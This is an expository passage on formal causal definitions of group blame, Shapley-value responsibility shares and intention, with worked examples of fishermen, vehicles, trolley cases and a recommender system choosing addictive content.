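The modified HP definition counts Ben's and Cara's overfishing jointly as a cause of the collapse. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect such results to another tradition, in which a group is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it. They turn a causal model into a game in which the agents' variables become moves. They prove that a group's actions are an actual cause of an outcome only if the group had a strategy in the game to prevent it, given that everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. Ben and Cara had such a strategy if Anna would still have taken no more than she actually did, but not if she would have responded to their restraint by taking another tonne.

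### How much the group could have done

Friedenberg and Halpern's solution has two steps: they measure the blameworthiness of the group, then divide it among the members.

The blameworthiness of a group depends on whether its members could have coordinated and how difficult or expensive that would have been, not on whether they wanted to. We would hardly blame fishermen for failing to agree on a catch limit if no two of them spoke the same language, but we would blame them a good deal if they could easily have met and set a fine for overfishing.

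A full model of everything that a group might do to coordinate would be hopelessly complicated. Friedenberg and Halpern leave out the meetings and the lobbying, and represent each possible result of coordination as an epistemic state, in which everyone has new probabilities of overfishing. They give each epistemic state a cost, which covers both bringing it about and the actions that the members then take. Write E₁ for the epistemic state as it was and E₂ for one that a group S could have brought about. Let δ be the amount by which the outcome φ is more probable in E₁ than in E₂, or 0 if it isn't. The group's blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

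gb(S, E₁, E₂, φ) = δ × (N − max(c(S, E₂) − c(S, E₁), 0)) / N

As with one agent, the group's overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value across all the alternatives open to it. A larger group is never less blameworthy than a smaller group within it, because every alternative open to the smaller group is also open to the larger one.

Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that a group has an epistemic state of its own, so they use either society's or that of one member.

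On the small lake, with free coordination, Ben alone and Cara alone each have blameworthiness 0. Anna alone, Ben and Cara together, and every other group have blameworthiness 1.

### The Shapley value

To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time. Each gets the amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when he or she joins. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining. With n agents, the share of agent j is

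db(j) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [gb(S) − gb(S without j)]

where the sum covers every group S that contains j, and |S| is the number of agents in it. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which j joins to complete exactly that group. There are six orders for the three fishermen.

| Order of joining | Anna | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna, Cara, Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
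| Ben, Anna, Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara, Anna, Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Cara, Anna | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cara, Ben, Anna | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Ben and Cara are no longer blameless. Now suppose they need an interpreter, who costs 90 with N = 100, to reach an agreement, and Anna can't help them agree for less. Their joint blameworthiness falls to 0.1, Anna's share rises to about 0.97, and Ben's and Cara's shares each fall to about 0.02.

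Friedenberg and Halpern justify this method with three axioms. Efficiency requires the members' shares to add up to the blame of the whole group. Symmetry requires that renaming the agents not change their shares. Strong Monotonicity requires that if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in a second, the agent's share be at least as large in the first as in the second. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

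Each axiom assumes something about fairness. Efficiency assumes that blame is a fixed quantity that can be divided among the agents with nothing left over. Friedenberg and Halpern expect that Cooper, who wrote about collective responsibility in 1968, would have rejected this axiom. He compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them.

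Symmetry means that only effects and costs can distinguish one agent from another. If Ben were the lake's warden, with a duty to protect the fish, his share would still equal Cara's, because the formula does not account for obligation, as with Tom's bodyguard. Strong Monotonicity makes an agent's share depend only on what the agent adds to each group's blame. This rules out dividing the blame in proportion to each agent's catch, which would give Anna 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Many people would think that division fairer.

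### A committee that fails to pass a bill

Friedenberg and Halpern test the method on a committee of seven. A bill needs four votes to pass, and everyone agrees that it should, but five members vote against it, perhaps to please their constituents. One of the five believes that each of the other six has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the bill. She also believes that a group of n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost a further 2000.

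If all seven had applied pressure, the chance of passing would have risen by about 0.453 at a cost of 700. Friedenberg and Halpern put the group's blameworthiness at about 0.390, which fits N = 5000, and the member's share at about 0.073. Changing one of her beliefs, or her vote, gives these results:

| What is different | Group | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
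| pressure adds 3n points, not 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| the others had a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| she voted for the bill | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group has less power to pass the bill, so its blame falls. Her own share rises slightly, because her vote matters more when the group has no other good way to pass it. In the last row, she voted for the bill but still gets some blame for its failure, only because she could also have put pressure on the others.

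Efficiency holds only if we use the same beliefs and costs for everyone. If we judge each member by her own beliefs, as Friedenberg and Halpern do here, each share is part of a different total, so the seven shares may not add up to the blame of any group. A court that wanted to divide a fixed sum would have to choose one epistemic state for all seven members.

### Agents that act repeatedly

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent a single action. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider agents that act repeatedly, with outcomes that depend partly on chance. In each state, all the agents choose actions at once, and these actions determine the probability of each possible next state. An agent's strategy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state.

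One approach starts with a yes-or-no definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its strategy and those of some group of other agents together guarantee the outcome, but the group's strategies alone do not. The degree of responsibility is based on v(A), the lowest probability the outcome could have if the agents in group A kept to their strategies and everyone else did their best to prevent it. Applying the Shapley value to v then gives each agent's share of responsibility.

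In their main example, two autonomous vehicles approach a junction in the snow. If it brakes, the first stops with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. They crash unless at least one of them stops, and neither brakes. If both keep to their strategies, the crash is certain, so v = 1. If only the first does, the second can brake, and v = 0.6. If only the second does, v = 0.2. If neither does, both brake, and v = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The degrees of responsibility are

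First vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

They sum to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The remaining 0.12 is crash risk that the vehicles could not have removed, and nobody is responsible for it.

Friedenberg and Halpern's method gives the same shares when braking and coordination have no cost. The first vehicle alone could have lowered the probability of a crash by 0.8, the second by 0.4, and both together by 0.88, so the first vehicle's share is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.4) = 0.64. The two methods always agree when there are no costs and we keep the strategies of everyone outside the group fixed. The amount a group could have prevented is then v for all the agents minus v for those outside the group, and using this amount in place of v doesn't change the Shapley value.

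The methods treat costs differently. If braking costs each vehicle 20 and N = 100, the group's best alternative is for only the first vehicle to brake, and the shares Friedenberg and Halpern's method assigns fall to 0.48 and 0.16. Mu and Najib include costs in the agents' rewards rather than in responsibility. They then look for strategies where no agent, caring about both its reward and its responsibility, would gain by changing its own strategy alone.

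The first vehicle gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. This is sensible if the difference comes from the road. But if the second vehicle had worn tyres, its owner would get a smaller share of the responsibility because he had neglected them. To avoid this, the model would have to include his earlier decision to neglect the tyres, as with the doctor who didn't read the literature.

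Another technical problem is that the yes-or-no definition and the degrees can disagree. If the first vehicle's strategy is to brake with probability 0.01, the strategies no longer guarantee a crash, so by the yes-or-no definition neither vehicle is responsible if one happens. Yet the degrees barely change, to about 0.63 and 0.24.

Making an avoidable outcome broader can lower an agent's degree of responsibility for it, contrary to what Mu and Najib claim. Suppose two farmers each leave a gate open. The first farmer's degree is 1 for "the first gate is open" but only 1/2 for "at least one gate is open", because the second farmer's gate would have been enough. Mu and Najib's proof wrongly assumes that an agent's Shapley value can't fall if v doesn't fall for any group. They don't need this assumption to show that the shares add up to the attributable value and that equal contributors get equal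 shares.

### When a group is one agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treated the fishermen as a single agent in order to blame them, but the fishermen did not behave like one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as one agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a machine-learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the whole system behaves as if it did. Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed causal model with two agents to a simpler one with a single agent that maximises reward. The system is one agent if the simpler model faithfully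 summarises the detailed one, including the effects of interventions.

Almost anything would pass this test if we could choose the goal freely, because an agent indifferent to everything is rational whatever it does. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour would change in some circumstances. They treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and measure how far different voting systems turn a set of voters into one agent.

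Jørgensen and colleagues' test depends on what a group does, while group blameworthiness depends on what it could have done. The three fishermen fail the test if the goal is to preserve the stock, but their group blameworthiness is 1. In effect, we blame them for not acting as one agent when they easily could have.

### One case, several answers

The table shows the methods applied to the small lake and the snowy junction, assuming that there are no costs and that each agent was certain what the others would do. The grip of the road is a background variable.

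| Measure | What it tells us | Anna, Ben, Cara | First and second vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's blame | how close the agent expected the act to come to being decisive | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | how much the agent could have lowered the risk alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Friedenberg and Halpern's group blameworthiness | how much the agents could have lowered the risk together | 1 for all three | 0.88 for both |
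| Friedenberg and Halpern's individual blameworthiness | the agent's share of the group's blame | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.64, 0.24 |
| Mu and Najib's responsibility | the agent's share of the avoidable risk | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.64, 0.24 |

Ben's score is 0, 1/6 or 1/2, although the facts and his beliefs stay the same. If he is deciding whether to overfish and can't influence the others, 0 is the relevant score, because his restraint would save nothing. If he could have talked to Cara, he should have, and a score of 0 doesn't reflect that.

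After the collapse, the right measure depends on its purpose. A court that divides a fixed sum in compensation needs shares that add up to that sum, as the Shapley value's do. Punishment has no fixed total, so three people who commit a murder together don't each receive a third of a sentence.

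## Intention as the outcomes that explain a choice

A man who diverts the trolley to save five people has a blameworthiness of 1 for the death on the side track. So does a man who diverts it because his enemy is standing there. Most people would see a large moral difference between the two, and it lies in what each man was trying to do.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify what an agent was trying to do by asking what would have made the act pointless. Ward and colleagues illustrate the idea with Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Suppose the watering also leaves a puddle on the path. She would still water the plants if the puddle were going to appear anyway, so she doesn't intend the puddle. In general, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if some alternative would be at least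 as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' version to exclude accidental misleading from its definition of deception.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the idea to define intending an act, intending to affect a variable, and intending to give that variable a particular value.

### Intending an act

An agent intended an act a if

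- he did a,
- he could have done something else, and
- a had at least as high an expected utility as every other act available to him.

An agent can intend an act only if there was an alternative, so nobody intends an epileptic seizure. Someone who obeys an order with a gun to his head intended to obey if the modeller lists refusing and dying as an available act, but not otherwise.

Comparing utilities excludes many accidents. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He had no reason to think the pedestrian was his uncle, so he would have preferred not to hit him and therefore didn't intend to.

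But sometimes an accident is also the best act available. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who can save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer that he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't intend to let go. This is right, but the modeller must already know that he let go by accident to leave out the alternative of holding on.

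Weakness of will is also a problem for the definition. A man who lights a cigarette believing he would be better off without it surely intends to light it, but he meets the definition only if we adjust his utilities to make smoking his best option.

### Intending to affect a variable

Suppose the agent did a. The reference set, REF(a), contains the alternatives with which we compare a, and never a itself. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of a. For a set of outcome variables O′, write EU(a′ | O′ as under a) for the expected utility of doing a′ if an intervention gave each variable in O′ the value that a would have given it. The agent intends to affect a variable O by doing a if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

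(a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ | O′ as under a) for some a′ in REF(a).

(b) No smaller part of O′, including the empty set, meets condition (a).

Condition (a) means that once the variables in O′ are settled, the agent has no remaining reason to prefer action a. Condition (b) removes any variables that aren't needed for this.

In the ordinary trolley problem, suppose each death counts as −1, so pulling the lever is worth −1. If the five were going to live anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth 0 and the agent wouldn't pull it, so the agent intends to affect whether they live. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, leaving the lever alone would be worth −6 and the agent would still pull it, so his death doesn't explain the choice.

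Condition (b) matters more when an act has several attractive results. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose planting the bomb carries a one-in-ten chance of jail, so the expected penalty is 20. Planting it is then worth 80, compared with 0 for not planting it.

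They also consider a version of Louis who wants both people dead and values each death at 50. Planting is worth 80 to him too. The table shows what not planting would be worth to him if some of the deaths were going to happen anyway.

| Deaths settled in advance | Rufus's death worth 100, Sibella's 0 | Each death worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
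| both | 100 | 100 |

When only Rufus's death has value, settling it raises the value of not planting to 100, which is more than 80. Settling both deaths also raises it to 100, but settling Sibella's adds nothing, so condition (b) rules out the larger set. Louis therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

When each death is worth 50 to Louis and only one is settled, not planting the bomb is worth only 50, so he would still plant it. If we considered the deaths one at a time, we would have to conclude that he intended neither. Settling both makes not planting worth 100, which is enough to change his choice. No smaller set is enough, so he intends to affect both.

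Other formal approaches have more difficulty with side effects. Some logics of intention imply that anyone who intends an outcome also intends certain of its consequences, which *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls the problem of side-effects. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour as evidence of an intention to reach a set of states if the agent maximises the probability of reaching them. By that test, planting the bomb is evidence that Louis intended to kill Sibella even when her death is worth nothing to him, since not planting it would have made her death less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can distinguish the two deaths because they use his utilities as well as his probabilities.

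This definition requires a longer calculation, because with n outcome variables, up to 2ⁿ sets might have to be checked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect this to be manageable in practice, because usually only a few outcomes affect an agent's utility.

### Intending a particular value

A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else can save him, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he certainly didn't intend the death. An agent therefore intends to bring about a particular value, O = o, only if

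- he intends to affect O,
- he thinks it possible that a will lead to O = o, and
- of all the values of O that he thinks a might lead to, none has a higher expected utility than o.

(The full version of the paper misprints the last condition by comparing o with itself. The conference version has it right.)

Suppose the surgeon values a cure at 100 and performing the operation at −5, and the operation has a 30 per cent chance of success. Operating is worth 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25, and not operating is worth 0. If the patient's fate would be the same without the operation as with it, not operating would be worth 30, which is more than operating. So the surgeon intends to affect the patient's fate, and since a cure is better than death, he intends a cure. He intends it even though the patient dies, because the definition doesn't require the intended outcome to happen.

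Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that at odds like these, most of us would say the surgeon hopes, rather than intends, to cure the patient. It would be even stranger to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000. The last condition also makes the jackpot the only prize he can intend to win, although he would be happy with $10,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes as hoped for, but they don't say how good an outcome must be.

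### Choosing the alternatives

Louis had only one alternative. When there are several, the choice of reference set can change the answer.

Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund one of two programmes. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, programme 2 is worth 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. He chooses programme 1.

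| Settled in advance | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, settling the schools is enough for Daniel to give up programme 1, because programme 2 would then be worth 9. Settling the clinics is not enough, and condition (b) rules out settling both. So he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although he values them equally. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he would give up programme 1 only if both were settled, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this answer. An earlier definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared an act with all the others, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) identifies the reference set as an important difference between the two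 approaches.

In another example, leaving out an alternative gives the wrong answer. A man can save Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or he can save George, or he can do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to him, ruining the shoes is worth −10.5, and the time and trouble of either rescue is worth −1. Saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5 in total and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George.

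If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intends to save George and has no intention concerning his shoes. But his shoes are the reason he didn't save Tom and Jim. We can add saving Tom and Jim to the reference set. That act would be worth 19 if his shoes were safe anyway, and 18.5 if George were safe anyway. Both values are more than 9, so with this larger set he intends both to save George and to spare his shoes.

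### Does the choice assume the answer?

In both examples, we knew which answer we wanted before we chose the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that this is ad hoc. They reply that comparing an act with every alternative can take too much computation, and that people often compare their act only with doing nothing. They expect the set to contain acts that are appropriate from various viewpoints, such as the default act and the act that society considers best.

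That rule fits both examples. Daniel's programme helps more schools and clinics in total than any alternative, so we can reduce his reference set to doing nothing. The man with the new shoes rejected the act that would have saved the most lives, so that act belongs in his reference set.

However, the rule makes Daniel's intentions depend on other people's values. Suppose society comes to value clinics so much more than schools that it considers programme 2 the best choice, while nothing about Daniel changes, including his utilities. Programme 2 now belongs in his reference set, so under the rule he no longer intends to support the clinics.

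A better defence is that the reference set is part of the question. Daniel chose programme 1 rather than programme 2 for the sake of the schools, and he chose it rather than doing nothing for the sake of both. Similarly, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's last example of this kind, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend, and turns down another that pays the same and would please his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. These answers don't conflict, and once we have chosen the comparison, his beliefs and utilities determine what he intends.

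But a court may want to know whether he intended an outcome at all. We could compare his act with each alternative separately, as Ward and colleagues do when they restate the definition, and count an outcome as intended if he intended it relative to at least one alternative. This gives the answers we wanted for Daniel and for the shoes.

Even then, we have to leave some alternatives out. Suppose Daniel could also have burned down a house, which would be worth −100 to him. Burning it down would be as good as programme 1 if the schools, the clinics and the house were all safe anyway, but not if only some of them were. So when arson is the alternative, the definition implies that Daniel funds programme 1 partly to keep the house standing. The definition has no rule for excluding arson, so whoever applies it has to decide that arson wasn't a relevant alternative.

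### The choice of variables

Having only two acts removes this freedom, but the modeller still chooses the variables. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main track before it reaches the five people. If the agent pulls the lever, the trolley will hit the man on the side track, and the collision will stop it. Let TH be 1 if the trolley hits him, D be 1 if he dies, and TS be 1 if the trolley stops in time to save the five:

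TH = A

D = TH

TS = TH

If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth −5. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, it would also stop, so leaving the lever alone would be worth −1, as good as pulling it. If the trolley were going to stop anyway without hitting him, leaving the lever alone would be worth 0. But if he were going to die anyway without being hit, leaving the lever alone would be worth −6. The agent therefore intends to hit the man and to stop the trolley, but not to kill him.

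Now drop TH, and let the man's death itself stop the trolley:

D = A

TS = D

If the man's death were settled in advance, the trolley would stop and leaving the lever alone would be worth −1, so the agent intends the death. The agent has done the same thing for the same reasons, but the model has one fewer variable.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend the model without TH if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. Otherwise the model with TH seems more accurate, because the trolley would stop even if the man survived. Philosophers dispute how finely we should describe an agent's means, and the definition can't resolve this because it takes the variables as given.

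Adding variables in this way doesn't excuse every killing. We can separate "the bomb hits Rufus" from "Rufus dies", but Louis still intends the death, because he inherits only if Rufus dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a man on an ordinary side track who plans to blow up ten other people. Fifteen people now die if the agent leaves the lever alone. Leaving it alone would be worth −10 if the five were safe anyway, −6 if the man were going to die anyway, and −1 if both were true. It is as good as pulling the lever only in the last case, so the agent intends to kill the man as well as to save the five.

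Adding a variable can also create an intention. Suppose a student decides to study, at a cost of 1. Studying will get her good grades, worth 10, and the grades will get her a job, also worth 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If the good grades were guaranteed whether or not she studied, the job would follow, and not studying would be the better choice, worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, and she would still study. Guaranteeing both would also make not studying better, but guaranteeing the grades alone is enough, so she intends to get good grades but not to get the job.

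Beckers pointed out this result to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Their remedy adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and attaches the value of 10 to that instead. Settling the accomplishment alone or the job alone makes not studying worth only 10, while settling both makes it worth 20. She now intends both, along with the grades that produce them.

The first model doesn't count the job as intended whenever the grades alone would be worth the effort of studying. If the student valued grades only as a way to get the job, guaranteeing the job would be enough to remove her reason to study, and she would intend both in either model. The extra variable is therefore needed only when she also values grades for their own sake, but a modeller has to notice this and add the right variable.

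Utilities raise a similar difficulty. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies the definition to a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance, killing everyone on board. Ashton objects that the utility function has to assign values to situations that make no sense, such as a payout without an explosion.

Whether the owner intends to collect the insurance can depend on how he would value a payout without an explosion. Suppose, with invented figures, that the payout is worth 100 to him, the deaths −10, and the free afternoon he would have if he didn't plant the bomb 1. Planting is then worth 90. If he would value a payout without an explosion at the full 100, settling the payout makes not planting worth 101, so he intends to collect the insurance. If he would value it at 0, settling the payout makes not planting worth only 1. Settling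 the explosion still makes not planting worth 91, because the payout would follow, so he intends the explosion but not the payout. The second utility function therefore implies that he didn't blow up the plane for the money, even though it differs from the first only about a situation that can't arise.

### When two acts are equally good

Condition (a) requires only that an alternative be as good as the chosen act. It follows, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not discuss this, that an agent doesn't intend to affect anything if the reference set contains an act exactly as good for him as the one he chose. In that case, condition (a) holds before we settle anything, so the empty set meets it. Every other set has the empty set as a smaller part and so fails condition (b).

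Suppose the expected penalty for planting the bomb is 100 instead of 20, and only Rufus's death has any value. Planting and not planting are both worth 0 to Louis. He plants the bomb, and Rufus dies. Louis intends to plant it, because no alternative is better, but he doesn't intend to kill Rufus. If the penalty were 99.99, he would intend to kill Rufus.

The same thing happens if planting is worth 80 and the reference set includes some other way of killing Rufus that is also worth 80. We could exclude that alternative from the set, but we can't do this when the only alternative is doing nothing. We also can't dismiss ties as numerical coincidences when we assess machines, because a machine may have several equally good policies, or rules for choosing its acts. The definition in *Towards Responsible AI* is worded to allow for this.

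The conference version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper avoids the problem by requiring the alternative to become strictly better than the chosen act. In a tie, the empty set no longer meets condition (a), but settling Rufus's death does, so Louis intends to kill him. This version fails when the act has no drawbacks. If Louis runs no risk of punishment, planting is worth 100, and so is not planting with Rufus's death settled. The alternative isn't strictly better, so this version wrongly implies that Louis doesn't intend to kill Rufus.

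Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's informal explanation mentions a condition missing from both formal definitions, that the agent prefers how a affects the variables in O′ to how a′ affects them. One possible repair is to add this condition, keep "at least as good", and look for the smallest sets that meet both requirements. The empty set always fails, since it contains no effects to prefer. Rufus's death passes when planting and not planting are tied, and also when Louis runs no risk. Sibella's death fails because Louis doesn't care about it.

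The repair doesn't help with Frankfurt's example, in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write that even if Jones is certain of this, he intends to kill Smith. Their definition gives this result if Jones would find shooting more unpleasant than poisoning, because the smallest set that makes not poisoning as good as poisoning then includes Smith's death. But if he cares only about whether Smith dies, the two choices are equally good and have the same effect on Smith, so neither the two published definitions nor the repaired one implies that Jones intends to kill him. Most people would say that he meant to kill Smith, whatever he believed about Black. Ward and colleagues disagree, and count it as a merit of their definition that agents can't intentionally cause what they believe they can't influence.

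## Intention to cause an outcome in particular circumstances

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition identifies which value of a variable an agent intends, but not the circumstances in which he intends it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a spy who has infiltrated an enemy navy and signals to its submarines where to go. He wants them to sail into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west, so he intends them to go east when the mines are in the east and west when the mines are in the west. If his signal doesn't get through and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines, he didn't cause that outcome intentionally, even though he wanted it.

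If the mines are equally likely to be on either side, the two directions are equally good on average. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that he intends the submarines to go east and also intends them to go west. Ward and colleagues' definition attributes each intention to him only in the contexts where it applies.

### Decisions and policies

Their definition uses a structural causal influence model, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed from a proposal by Philip Dawid. This is a structural causal model whose variables are divided into chance, decision and utility. Every variable has an equation except the decision. The agent supplies the missing equation by choosing a policy, which gives its decision for each thing it might observe. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions work as before. The agent's task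 is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility.

The main example is a recommender system that tries to keep a viewer watching. X is the viewer's preference, which is comedy or drama with probability 0.5 each. The system observes X and then chooses D, which can be comedy, drama or addictive content. H is 1 if the viewer watches and 0 otherwise, and U is the system's utility:

H = 1 if D = X or D = addictive; otherwise H = 0

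U = H

| Policy | Viewer who prefers comedy | Viewer who prefers drama | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| always show addictive content | watches | watches | 1 |
| match the viewer's preference | watches | watches | 1 |
| always show comedy | watches | doesn't watch | 0.5 |

### Three stages

Ward and colleagues build their definition from the simplest case, where one outcome is enough to explain the choice, as with Alice and her plants. In another example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, but the loss of the car is a side effect.

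The next stage allows for reasons that are enough only in combination, as when Louis wanted both Rufus and Sibella dead. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 7. If one benefit is guaranteed whether or not she gives, keeping the money is worth only 4 and she still gives. If two are guaranteed, keeping it is worth 8 and she doesn't give. Each benefit belongs to a pair that is just large enough to change her choice when guaranteed, so she intends each of them.

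The last stage extends the same idea from outcomes to contexts. We look for the smallest set of contexts in which guaranteeing the outcome would make the alternative just as good. This requires a new kind of intervention, called a contextual intervention, which overrides a variable's equation only in a chosen set of contexts instead of in every context, as an ordinary intervention does. For the spy, we can fix the submarines' direction in the contexts where his signal arrives and leave it random in the others.

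In full, an agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables O in context e if there is a set of variables Y that contains O, with a set of contexts for each variable in Y, such that

1. e is in the set of contexts for every variable in O.
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ | Y as under π in those contexts) for some policy π′ in the reference set.
3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller set of contexts for any of them, meets condition 2.

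Condition 2 is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition (a) with a contextual intervention in place of an ordinary one. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be, so Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention.

### Which viewers the recommender intends to keep

Suppose that the recommender always shows addictive content, which is worth 1, and that the reference set contains only the policy of always showing comedy.

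| Viewers whose watching we guarantee | Expected utility of always showing comedy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| those who prefer comedy | 0.5 |
| those who prefer drama | 1 |
| both | 1 |

If drama fans were guaranteed to watch, always showing comedy would be as good as always showing addictive content. Guaranteeing that comedy fans watch would make no difference, because they would watch the comedy anyway. So the recommender intentionally causes drama fans to watch, but not comedy fans. If the reference policy were always to show drama, the recommender would intentionally cause comedy fans to watch, but not drama fans. With both policies in the reference set, it intentionally causes both groups to watch.

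If we add the policy of matching preferences to the reference set, it meets condition 2 before we guarantee anything, because it is already worth 1. The result then depends on how we read condition 3. If a smaller set can meet condition 2 with any policy in the reference set, the empty set does so, and the recommender no longer intentionally causes anyone to watch. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same problem with ties. If we instead keep the same alternative policy throughout, the comparison with always showing comedy doesn't change, and the recommender still intends to keep the drama fans.

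The wording permits both readings, but Ward and colleagues' proofs work with one alternative at a time, which favours the second. The second reading also gives the more sensible result, because the recommender has a reason to prefer addictive content to constant comedy, and adding an equally good third option doesn't remove that reason. But if matching preferences is the only alternative, the recommender intends nothing on either reading, because the model contains no reason for it to choose addictive content over matching.

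### The viewer who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues find two faults in the 2018 definition of intending a particular value. Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome it can't influence, and it can fail to intend the outcome that was its real reason for acting, because a better outcome was possible. They illustrate both faults with a viewer who sometimes falls asleep with the app running.

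As an example with invented figures, let H be the number of hours the app plays, and let U = H. The viewer is a comedy fan with probability 0.4, a drama fan with probability 0.4, and asleep with probability 0.2. Either kind of fan plays one hour of anything that holds their attention. If the viewer is asleep, the app plays for eight hours, whatever it shows. Always showing addictive content has an expected utility of 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.4, and always showing comedy has one of 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.

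Settling H everywhere would raise the value of always showing comedy to 2.4, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the recommender intends to affect H. The best value of H that it thinks possible is 8, so the definition implies that it intends the app to play for eight hours, not one. This is backwards, because the recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, and it chose addictive content to get the extra hour from drama fans. Even if we said that it only hopes for a sleeping viewer, the definition would still leave out the hour it was trying to get.

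Under the new definition, we only have to guarantee that the drama fans watch for an hour to raise the value of always showing comedy to 2.4. The recommender therefore intentionally causes them to watch for an hour. The smallest set of contexts doesn't include the one where the viewer is asleep, because fixing H there changes nothing.

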